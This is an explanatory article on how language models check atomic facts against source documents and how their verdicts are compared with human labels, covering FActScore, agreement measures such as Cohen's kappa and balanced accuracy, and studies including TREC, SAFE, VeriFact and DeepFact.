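# Language models as verifiers of atomic facts: model capability and agreement with human judgements

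## What checking an atomic fact against a source involves

Language models write biographies, summaries and long answers that mix correct and incorrect statements, often within one sentence. A common way to check such a text is to split it into short statements, find a trustworthy document relevant to each, and have a second language model decide whether the document supports the statement. Each of these statements is an *atomic fact*, a single piece of information that a reader can check on its own. The *source* is the document, passage or record the fact is checked against. The *verifier* is the model that reads both and returns a label called the *verdict*, usually "supported" or "not supported".

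Much later work follows the form of the procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. They introduced it because checking one short biography by hand cost about $4, and because a single judgement on a whole text, or even a whole sentence, was too coarse: 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote for them mixed supported and unsupported facts. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) also splits answers into facts, because a checker that grades a whole answer at once misses isolated errors among correct statements. *LLMpedia* (2026), which writes out a model's knowledge as encyclopedia articles, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, both follow *FActScore*'s sequence of steps.

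### From a sentence to a score

The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at the Sorbonne from 1906" yields four atomic facts. In this example, the only source for checking them is an invented passage: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris as a student. She received the Nobel Prize in Physics, later the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and taught at the Sorbonne."

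| Atomic fact | What the passage contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | The birthplace | Supported |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | Both prizes, by name | Supported |
| Marie Curie taught at the Sorbonne. | The post | Supported |
| Marie Curie's teaching at the Sorbonne began in 1906. | No year | Not supported |

A language model usually does the splitting, with a few worked examples in its prompt. Where to split is less settled than it looks in the table. If the splitter kept "taught at the Sorbonne from 1906" as one fact, there would be three facts, the passage would support two of them, and the score would drop from 0.75 to 0.67 even though the text, the source and the verifier hadn't changed. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) had people and seven language models split German administrative documents under the same written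 guidelines, and found large differences in how finely conditions and joined clauses were split. The comparison between people covered only three documents, but the models differed across a set of 800.

Some sentences contain nothing to check. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an answer about beetroot that says the pigment betacyanin "is like a superhero cape". Its splitter drops such material, along with opinions and advice. Human raters preferred its lists of claims 93% of the time over those from an earlier splitter that keeps everything.

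Each fact must also make sense on its own. In the Curie sentence, the words "taught at the Sorbonne" have no subject, so the splitter has to add the name. Song and colleagues found that the original FActScore splitter could produce facts such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which a verifier cannot tie to any person. Self-contained rewriting adds the missing name, date or other detail, either during the split or as a separate step.

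The next task is to find the source passage. For a summary this is easy, because the source is the article that the summary condenses. For an open-ended answer, a program has to search for it. The FActScore software searches Wikipedia with the topic and the fact together and gives the verifier the five most relevant passages (Lage and Ostermann, 2025, *OpenFActScore*). Song and colleagues use the fact itself as a web query and keep up to ten results. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), which built a Japanese test set of 1,913 facts from model answers, accepts only pages from 1,397 approved web domains. It excludes two fact-checking sites, whose articles might reveal the verdict.

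If a search misses the passage that supports a fact, the verdict is the same as if no support existed. *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), which describes a competition run by the US standards institute NIST, estimates that the 100 sentences its search engine ranked highest for a statement included only about 80% of the supporting sentences in the collection. Taking a passage out of its document can also hide support for a fact. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper sentence about "the Texan" supports a statement about Lance Armstrong only for a reader who has seen the earlier part of the article.

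The verifier then judges the fact against the passage. The FActScore prompt consists of the retrieved passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". A program then looks for the first "True" or "False" in the reply, or compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words.

The last step turns the verdicts into a score. For a text $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a source $C$, Min and colleagues define

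$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the source supports the fact and 0 when it does not, so the Curie sentence scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. The FActScore of a model $M$ is the average of $f$ over the texts $M_x$ that it writes for a set of prompts $X$, leaving out the prompts it declines to answer:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

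The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the contents of the source neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but other material may not. In Niwa and colleagues' test set, only a quarter of the facts directly answered the user's question, yet under equal weights an error in any other fact lowers the score as much as an error in the answer. The score also measures precision but not coverage, so a biography consisting only of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would score a perfect 1.

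### Support and truth

The fourth fact in the table, that Curie began teaching at the Sorbonne in 1906, is true. But the passage contains no date, so the correct verdict is "not supported". Conversely, a false fact is supported if the passage contains the same error.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turn the distinction into a test. A passage P supports a statement s if a typical reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". They leave the question of whether P is reliable to other methods. The NIST guidelines add that a reader may combine background knowledge with the passage, but may not decide the matter from background knowledge alone. A reader may therefore count a physics prize and a chemistry prize as two Nobel Prizes, but may not fill in 1906 from memory.

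Language models have trouble judging a fact by the source alone because their training data already cover people like Marie Curie. When Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT facts from another model's biographies without any source passages, it labelled so many of them true that the estimated score was 82.1%, compared with 42.5% from human checkers using Wikipedia. When the prompt included retrieved passages, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 47.6%.

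Even a careful person's verdict can depend on what counts as the source. An annotator in Min and colleagues' project rejected the statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his Wikipedia page did not mention it, although the newspaper's page did. Min and colleagues classed the label as an annotation error, which is fair only if the source is all of Wikipedia rather than just the page about Arbore.

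### Two labels or three

A fact can be "not supported" because the source contradicts it or because the source does not address it. The Curie passage does not address the fourth fact, but if it gave 1908 as the year, it would contradict that fact. Many datasets label the two cases separately. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 185,445 statements for checking against Wikipedia, uses the labels Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo, and Niwa and colleagues use the same three. Song and colleagues count a fact as supported only if every part of it is backed by the source, but as contradicted if even one part is contradicted. Their third label, inconclusive, covers both missing and conflicting evidence.

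Other projects merge the labels into two. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, pooled 14 datasets and counted "contradictory" statements as "not attributable". Two labels are enough for someone who only wants to know which statements a source supports, but an editor deciding whether to delete a statement or look for a better source also needs to know whether the source contradicts it.

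The choice also changes the score, so two published scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same rule for facts that the source does not address. FActScore counts such facts as failures, which gives the Curie sentence 3 out of 4. *LLMpedia* computes precision as supported facts divided by supported plus contradicted facts, and *Stick to What You Know* likewise leaves out facts labelled "Not known", so the Curie sentence scores 3 out of 3 under either rule. The human labels of Niwa and colleagues comprise 929 supported, 250 refuted and 559 undecided facts, so the supported share is 53% with the undecided facts in the denominator and 79% without them.

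### Agreement with people as the test

The definitions from NIST and from Rashkin and colleagues both depend on what a human reader would conclude, so verifiers are usually tested by giving people the same facts and sources and comparing the verifier's labels with theirs, which are called the *human verdicts*. These verdicts are the standard only by convention, since support can't be measured directly and people also disagree with one another. In a guide for medical researchers, McHugh quotes Jacob Cohen, the statistician who devised the best-known measure of agreement, as saying that there is typically "no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

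The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of facts on which the person and the verifier give the same verdict. When one label dominates, this share can be high by chance. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova (2016), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, imagine two raters who each put 90% of items into one category and 10% into the other at random. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the items.

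Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j \frac{A_j}{N} \cdot \frac{B_j}{N}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $N$ is the number of facts. $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the number of times the person and the verifier, respectively, use label $j$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

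Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 facts supported, a verifier labels 90 supported, and the two agree on 86. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. A verifier that answered "supported" every time would agree with the same person on 80% of the facts but have a kappa of 0.

Differences of this size occur in practice. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated inspection of biological samples in which agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555. A common scale calls kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but McHugh considers that too generous and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. Kappa is also flawed because its correction for chance assumes that both raters guess on every item, independently and at their usual rates, which trained raters do not do. McHugh advises calculating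 both percent agreement and kappa.

### What "stronger model" can mean

*Capability* is a model's general strength, which people judge by several signs, including its number of parameters, its generation, its ability to reason through a problem in steps, and its results on broad benchmarks. These signs often rank models differently. Seo and colleagues compared verifiers from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,590 pairs of statement and document, using macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight. Size helped within the Llama family, where Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 67.2 and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scored 78.1. But two smaller models beat the 70-billion Llama, with Qwen2.5 (32 billion) and the specialist verifier MiniCheck (7 billion) both scoring 81.2. A 70-billion Llama with extra training in step-by-step reasoning scored 81.7, 3.6 points more than the ordinary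 version of the same size.

MiniCheck's developers trained it for this one job, and its result does not make it a more capable model in general. It fell well behind the best general model on statements that require several steps of reasoning. A model can also be good at one part of the pipeline and bad at another. Lage and Ostermann found that the open model Olmo was nearly the best of four at splitting texts into facts but the worst at verifying them. Its scores differed from the human ones by a total of 55.6 percentage points over three sets of biographies, compared with 12.2 for Gemma.

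A model's generation is a loose guide to its capability because developers release small and large models under the same version number. Price is an even looser guide because it also depends on hardware, competition and discounts, and the price per word understates the cost per fact of a verifier that writes out long reasoning before each verdict. Scores also depend partly on the prompt, which affects any comparison between models. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved the scores of 11 of the 12 general models that Seo and colleagues tried.

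### Checks that need earlier context

Verifying each Curie fact requires an *entailment check*, which determines whether a given text supports a given statement. To check "Marie Curie taught at the Sorbonne", a verifier needs only the passage and that fact. The correct verdict doesn't depend on the other three facts or on the order in which the verifier checks them.

Checking a fact can also require *earlier context*, the previous turns, statements or reasoning steps that a verdict depends on apart from the source passage. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The source passage contains all the evidence the check requires, Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the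 album's release date, but a verifier that receives only the passage and the reply cannot determine which moment the reply refers to. Replacing "he" with Harrison's name is not enough, because whether he was 25 depends on the date. Once someone rewrites the reply as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", the verifier can check it by subtracting the dates in the passage.

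## Collecting human verdicts to compare a model with

A verifier's labels may agree poorly with human verdicts because the verifier is weak, the human readers were careless, the definition of support was vague, or the readers and the verifier had access to different text.

### Building the comparison set

The facts should come from the kind of text that the verifier will check in use, because agreement varies with the text. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to check summaries of hospital stays against the patients' records. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of atomic facts when a language model had written the summary, but on only 73.3% when hospital staff had written it. The staff had drawn on notes and conversations missing from the records in the study, so more of their statements had no clear support.

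The annotators also need written definitions, and partial support is the hardest case to define. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which describes a competition in writing reports with citations, counts a partly supported sentence as not supported, because the label "partial" does not record which part lacks support. Without a clear rule, two careful readers can label the same claim differently. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a comparison of two ways of answering questions from research documents, an automatic scorer labelled 40 of 100 claims partial, while two outside annotators used that label 10 and 3 times. Splitting sentences into atomic facts removes some of these cases. On the model-written hospital summaries, clinicians agreed on 84.7% of whole sentences, about four percentage points less than on atomic facts.

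Annotators and the model also need to read the same source text. The scorer in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* at first agreed with the two annotators on only 54 and 50 of the 100 claims. It had rejected 14 claims that both annotators accepted, and in all 14 cases the software had cut the passage short. For 13 of them, some of the claim's key terms came after the cut. Part of the disagreement therefore came from a software fault rather than the model's judgement, which a reader could not tell from the agreement figure alone.

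Min and colleagues hired freelance fact-checkers and gave them a two-hour qualification test. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), annotators pick up to three sentences of evidence from the source before they score a statement. This makes it harder to answer from memory and leaves a record for anyone who later reviews the label.

At least two people should label each fact without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) did this when they re-checked older datasets. Two of them labelled each disputed item separately, in shuffled order and with all earlier labels hidden, then discussed the items they disagreed on. Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label each statement and took the majority verdict. When all three differed, two more labelled the statement, and if those two also differed, a third joined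 them to settle it by discussion.

Many projects save money by double-labelling only a sample. Min and colleagues did so for 10% of their tasks and found agreement of 88% to 96%, depending on which model had written the text. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), with a similar design, reports 74.4% to 85.3%. These agreement rates indicate how noisy the labels are, but double-labelling a sample does not correct errors in the rest.

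Facts that stay unclear even after discussion belong in a separate group. If annotators have to pick one of two labels, a verifier that disagrees with their guess on an unclear fact may be marked wrong. Two annotators who audited 120 pairs of test cases for *SameFact* (2026) could answer "unclear". On the two main questions, neither passed a case that the other failed, and most disagreements were between "pass" and "unclear". Labels supplied by a model also need a separate group. The RAGTIME organisers used GPT-5 Mini to fill in 7,961 labels that their assessors had not provided, and comparing a verifier with those labels would measure agreement between two models.

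### The TREC 2024 support study

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with human assessors in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC is a yearly evaluation of search systems for which NIST provides the assessors. For the RAG track, teams submitted systems that answer a question in sentences and cite web passages for each one. The study covers 45 submissions and 36 topics, with 10,907 human labels. The assessors judged whole sentences, not atomic facts, and read only the first of up to 20 passages cited for each sentence so that they could cover more topics.

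The labels had three levels: "full support" means that the passage backs all the information in the sentence, "partial support" that it backs some of it, and "no support" that it backs none. GPT-4o received one sentence and one passage at a time and returned a label without an explanation. On 22 topics the assessors labelled sentences without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two matched exactly for 56% of the sentences. On the other 14 topics the assessors saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, and the labels matched for 72% of the sentences.

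| Who labelled | Sentences | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors, from scratch | 6,742 | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, same sentences | 6,742 | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |
| Assessors, editing GPT-4o's labels | 4,165 | 43.5% | 25.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o, same sentences | 4,165 | 49.1% | 31.9% | 19.0% |

GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessor in the from-scratch topics, choosing a higher level of support for about 31% of the sentences and a lower one for 13%. The most common disagreement, at 15.1% of all sentences, was "partial" from GPT-4o against "none" from the assessor. With these label frequencies, chance alone would produce 34% agreement, so the observed 56% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33. For a user who only wants to know whether a passage supports the whole sentence, "partial" and "none" can count as one label, and the published figures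 then imply 74% agreement and a kappa of about 0.47.

Agreement was closer on how the systems ranked. The rankings of submissions by GPT-4o's labels and by human labels had a Kendall's tau correlation above 0.79, where 1 means the same order. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found the same pattern a year later with the open model GPT-OSS 120B, which ranked systems much as the assessors did but differed from them more on single topics. Individual errors partly cancel out over many sentences, so a verifier can be reliable enough to compare two systems but not to decide whether to delete a particular sentence.

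### When people see the model's label first

The model and the prompt were the same, so the rise from 56% to 72% does not mean that GPT-4o got better. An assessor who sees "partial support" on the screen needs a reason to overrule it, and borderline sentences seldom give one. A tired assessor may also accept the label without reading the whole passage. In both cases the human verdict depends on the model's, so the agreement figure partly measures how willing people are to accept a suggestion.

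The pattern of disagreements fits this explanation. Thakur and colleagues observed that assessors who edited GPT-4o's labels tended to accept them unless they were obviously wrong. Total disagreement was 44% when assessors labelled from scratch and 28% when they edited, but the most extreme disagreement, "full support" from GPT-4o against "no support" from the assessor, did not shrink (5.9% and 6.3%). Some of the difference may still have other causes. The two conditions used different topics, and the 14 edited ones may have been easier. Seeing a label can also help an assessor find support they would have missed. Randomly assigning the sentences within each topic between the two conditions would have ruled out topic difficulty as a cause.

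### Who was right when they disagreed

Thakur and colleagues then sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had an independent person relabel them. In the from-scratch topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the NIST assessor in 31%, and chose the remaining label in the other 18%. In the edited topics, the person agreed with GPT-4o in 52% of cases and with the assessor in 37%. The person's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.29 in the from-scratch topics and 0.27 in the edited topics, and their kappa with the assessors was −0.03 and 0.07.

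This is good evidence against treating the assessors' labels as the truth, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o labels support more accurately than people, because the third reader was one person with their own labelling habits. That reader labelled half of the sample "full support", whereas GPT-4o labelled about half "partial" and the assessors labelled 47% "no support". Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, but two language models may well make the same mistakes.

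If GPT-4o and the assessors were both right wherever they agreed, the re-check implies that GPT-4o's accuracy on the from-scratch topics was about 78% and the assessors' about 70%. Nobody re-checked the labels they agreed on, so these figures don't count errors that both made.

GPT-4o and the human assessors typically made different mistakes. GPT-4o confused terms with related meanings, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and so answered "full support" too readily, and it gave "partial support" to sentences that merely shared a theme with the passage. The assessors mainly erred by reading carelessly, missing support in the middle or at the end of a passage. One of them answered "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Occasionally an assessor accepted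 a sentence that the passage did not support at all, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that the assessor was relying on memory.

### SAFE and the choice of source

In a 2024 paper, Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind called the performance of their verifier, SAFE, "superhuman". SAFE splits an answer into atomic facts and checks each one with Google Search. VentureBeat reported that it matched human labels on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts, and that in a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 and the crowd workers in 19.

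The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. But the human labels came from the FActScore project, where Min and colleagues paid their tested fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour, so low skill is not an obvious explanation. The bigger problem is that the workers and SAFE used different sources. The FActScore workers checked each fact against English Wikipedia, as Lage and Ostermann describe, while SAFE searched the whole web. The people who re-labelled the 100 disagreements could also search the whole web.

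A worker can be right to answer "not supported" from the page at hand, as with Zamfir Arbore's newspaper, and still be marked wrong by a re-annotator who searches more widely and finds the statement correct. The split of 76 to 19 therefore combines real misreadings with correct readings of a smaller source, in unknown proportions.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of them, while the original FActScore method, which looks only at Wikipedia, agreed on 70.0%. SAFE's agreement with these annotators, who could search as widely as it did, was 12 points higher than its agreement with the Wikipedia-only workers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of facts differ, but it suggests that much of the original disagreement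 came from the difference in sources. Labelling the same disagreements twice, once against Wikipedia and once against the web, would settle whether it did. The SAFE study gives good reason to search beyond Wikipedia, but it does not establish that a model reads a given source better than a trained person.

### How label errors hide differences between models

Errors in the human labels lower the measured score of any verifier that is right more often than wrong, and they cost the best verifiers the most. Suppose there are two labels, a share $e$ of the human labels is wrong at random, and a verifier's true accuracy is $a$. The verifier agrees with the human label when both are right, which happens at rate $a(1-e)$, or when both are wrong, at rate $(1-a)e$:

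$$\text{agreement} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Any real difference in accuracy between two verifiers therefore shrinks by the factor $1-2e$.

| Share of human labels wrong | Agreement at accuracy 0.90 | Agreement at accuracy 0.98 | Agreement of a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.860 | 0.932 | 0.950 |
| 0.10 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| 0.20 | 0.740 | 0.788 | 0.800 |

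If 10% of the human labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.82, and one with a true accuracy of 0.98 scores 0.884. The better model makes a fifth as many mistakes, but it disagrees with the labels only about a third less often, 11.6% of the time instead of 18%.

Error rates of this size occur in practice. When Thorne and colleagues re-checked 227 examples from FEVER, they found 91.2% correctly labelled. Nahum and colleagues examined 160 examples from each of four factual consistency datasets and found that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. Correcting them raised the measured performance of language models by up to 15%.

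However, their method tends to favour the models, because they re-labelled only the examples on which a group of models disagreed with the original label. A correction could therefore only turn a disagreement into an agreement, and labels that the models and the original annotators both got wrong stayed in the data. Even so, the models were not usually right in these disputes. In the summarisation dataset they disputed 39.4% of labels, while the experts found 16.9% to be wrong. Seo and colleagues also corrected the labels in a set called ClearFacts before comparing verifiers.

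The formula assumes that errors are random, but human errors often follow a pattern. In FEVER, experts without a time limit searched for all the evidence on a sample of claims. The regular annotators had found only 72% of it, although 95% of what they selected was right. People who overlook evidence will tend to answer "not supported" too often. A verifier that overlooks the same evidence will agree with these people, while a stronger one that finds it will be marked wrong.

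### Agreement between people as a practical ceiling

Once a verifier agrees with one person's labels about as often as a second person does, those labels are of little use for telling whether a newer model is better. Agreement between people is therefore a practical ceiling, though a verifier can exceed it when several people have cleaned up the labels.

VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues, searches a patient's record for relevant facts and has the open model Llama 3.1 70B judge each statement. Its best configurations matched the adjudicated labels on 88.8% of atomic facts and 92.7% of sentences from model-written summaries. The clinicians had agreed with one another on 88.5% of these facts and 84.7% of these sentences. Chung and colleagues took this to suggest that the system checks facts better than the average clinician.

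The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because both clinicians' errors reduce their agreement with each other, while the system was compared with labels from which voting had removed many errors. If two clinicians are each right with probability $a$ and err independently, they agree about $a^2 + (1-a)^2$ of the time. Agreement of 88.5% then implies that each is right about 94% of the time, and 84.7% implies about 92%. By this estimate, the average clinician is more accurate than the system on atomic facts and roughly as accurate on sentences.

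The estimate would overrate the clinicians if they tended to overlook the same things. Scoring each clinician against the majority of the others would be fairer. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the individual labels for the final 13,070 statements, so researchers with access to the data could run that comparison.

Overall agreement among clinicians was high because most facts were plainly supported. For atomic facts from model-written summaries that at least one clinician labelled "Not Supported", agreement was only 34%. When three readers split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), so the figure is about what one would see if nearly every such fact had split the panel. Hospitals buy a verifier to catch unsupported facts, and the human labels are least settled on those facts.

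### Auditing the labels on hard claims

Even specialists label some claims poorly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied sentences from long research reports written by AI agents. Checking one sentence can take hours of searching the scientific literature, far more work than an entailment check. The researchers recruited PhD students to check reports in their own specialties and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, including 120 in which they had planted an error.

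Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, so the experts evidently accepted many planted errors. Adding more experts was not an easy fix, because in a pilot, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Huang and colleagues instead had the experts audit their labels in three further rounds. When an AI verifier's verdict differed from the current label, the expert saw the verdict and the reasons for it, then decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%, with a stronger verifier in each round.

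This might seem to contradict the warning about showing people a model's label. But these experts had first labelled every claim by themselves, they saw evidence along with the verdict, and the known answers made any harm countable. The published percentages correspond to the following counts for the first audit round:

| Before the audit | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and verifier both right | 64 | 64 |
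| Expert wrong, verifier right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, verifier wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert and verifier both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The verifier misled the experts on 4 claims and helped them correct 32. The audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both the experts and the verifier had got wrong. No group of experts rechecked their verdicts without a verifier, so the study can't separate the verifier's help from the benefit of checking again.

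Audited labels may also favour the verifiers whose arguments led to the changes. Two of the three auditing rounds used versions of DeepFact-Eval, which scored 83.4% when Huang and colleagues later tested it on the resulting benchmark. They acknowledge that repeated updates can fit the labels to a verifier's tendencies, and plan a new expert review whenever changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. The hidden claims are a further safeguard, because no verifier's argument can change their answers.

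## Measuring agreement and correcting scores for verifier errors

Suppose people label 1,000 facts and find 800 of them supported, for a score of 80%. Verifier A accepts 780 of those 800 facts and 100 of the other 200. Verifier B accepts 700 of the 800 and 20 of the 200. Both verifiers agree with people on 880 facts, or 88%. But A accepts 880 facts in total, for a score of 88%, while B accepts 720, for a score of 72%.

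### What each measure is for

| Measure | A | B | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 10% | Whether the verifier can guard against unsupported facts |
| False rejection rate | 2.5% | 12.5% | How much sound text people will have to recheck |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 | Which verifier to use for comparing systems |
| Macro F1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | Which verifier to use for flagging facts, given a realistic mix of labels |
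| Pass rate minus people's pass rate | +8 points | −8 points | Whether to report the score without correction |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.67 | Whether agreement exceeds chance |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of unsupported facts that the verifier calls supported. For A it is 100 out of 200, so a hospital that used A to catch invented statements would miss half of them. The *false rejection rate* is the share of supported facts that the verifier calls unsupported. A does better than B on this measure, wrongly rejecting 20 facts where B rejects 100.

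*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of supported facts that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported facts that it rejects. For A that is (0.975 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.74. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why this average matters for comparing systems. If the true scores of two systems differ by some amount, the verifier's scores differ by that amount multiplied by

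$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$$

This factor, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 0.475 for A and 0.775 for B, so a true difference of 10 points between two systems is measured as 4.75 points with A and 7.75 with B.

*Macro F1* is the average of two F1 scores, one for each label. The F1 score for "not supported" is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct rejections}}{2 \times \text{correct rejections} + \text{false rejections} + \text{false acceptances}}$$

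and the score for "supported" has the same form, with correct acceptances in place of correct rejections. A's F1 for "not supported" is 0.63, mainly because it finds only half of the unsupported facts. B's is 0.75, held down because only 180 of its 280 rejections are right. Macro F1 therefore takes into account how many flags are false alarms, which balanced accuracy does not.

The last kind of error is in the *pass rate*, the share of all facts that a verifier or a person accepts. A verifier with high agreement can still get the pass rate wrong if most of its errors are in the same direction. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 Mini with human labels on 1,853 short answers and finds 95.3% agreement. The model accepted only 0.46% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones. With these error rates, a system that was right 80% of the time would score about 73%.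 The true false rejection rate was probably higher, because the researchers had discarded 147 answers that the judge first rejected and then accepted on a second check.

### When most facts are supported

Balanced accuracy depends only on the two error rates, while the other summary measures also depend on the proportion of facts that are supported. If A and B kept their error rates but people found 95% of the facts supported, A's agreement would rise to 95% and B's would stay at 88%. A would also overtake B on kappa (0.48 against 0.37) and macro F1 (0.74 against 0.68), although it would still accept half of the unsupported facts.

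Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for this reason. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the best judge for ranking systems in 75% of cases, compared with 71% for macro F1 and 68% for plain agreement. The simulated judges had error rates from 0 to 100%, so the advantage may differ on a shortlist of real verifiers. Collot and colleagues also reject kappa, because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. But human verdicts on support are fallible, and kappa is still useful for comparing two annotators when neither is the standard.

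Plain agreement can be badly misleading when most items have the same label, as an example from outside fact-checking shows. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd et al., 2026) tested LLM judges on whether a short description matched the code that a model went on to write. Human annotators labelled 122 of 130 descriptions as matches. GPT-5 agreed with them on 93.8% of items, but its kappa was only 0.18 because it recognised just one of the eight non-matches. A judge that always answered "match" would have had the same agreement rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on only three more items (96.2%), but it recognised six of the eight non-matches and had a kappa of 0.69.

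Eight negative items are too few to measure either judge well. An exact 95% interval for six out of eight runs from about 35% to 97%. If the text to be checked is mostly accurate, a test set needs extra unsupported facts. Its builders should then report the two error rates separately, because agreement, kappa and macro F1 on the enriched set won't carry over to ordinary text.

### Score errors in published tests

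*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five verifiers on 11 datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim, usually a whole sentence. The verifiers were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. All were released by 2024, so newer models may make smaller errors.

GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, about 77%, but they often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia compared them on 14 datasets, four of which came from splitting a single dataset. On five of the 14, fewer than half of the claims rejected by either verifier were rejected by both. A developer who reads the rejected claims to find a system's weaknesses could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the verifier. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, both had a balanced accuracy of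 about 60%, but their errors were nearly opposite. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 47% of unsupported claims and rejected 32% of supported ones, while MiniCheck accepted 33% of unsupported claims and rejected 47% of supported ones.

The verifiers' scores for systems were also inaccurate. In one set of summaries of media interviews, people judged about 20% of the sentences from each of six systems unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo judged 6% to 13% unsupported, and the smallest MiniCheck model 30% to 36%. The errors were larger when one unsupported sentence was enough to fail a summary. For one system, 49% of the summaries failed under human judgements and 19% under GPT-4 Turbo's.

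Word overlap with the source explains part of this. The verifiers tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source and to accept unsupported claims that closely copied its wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap.

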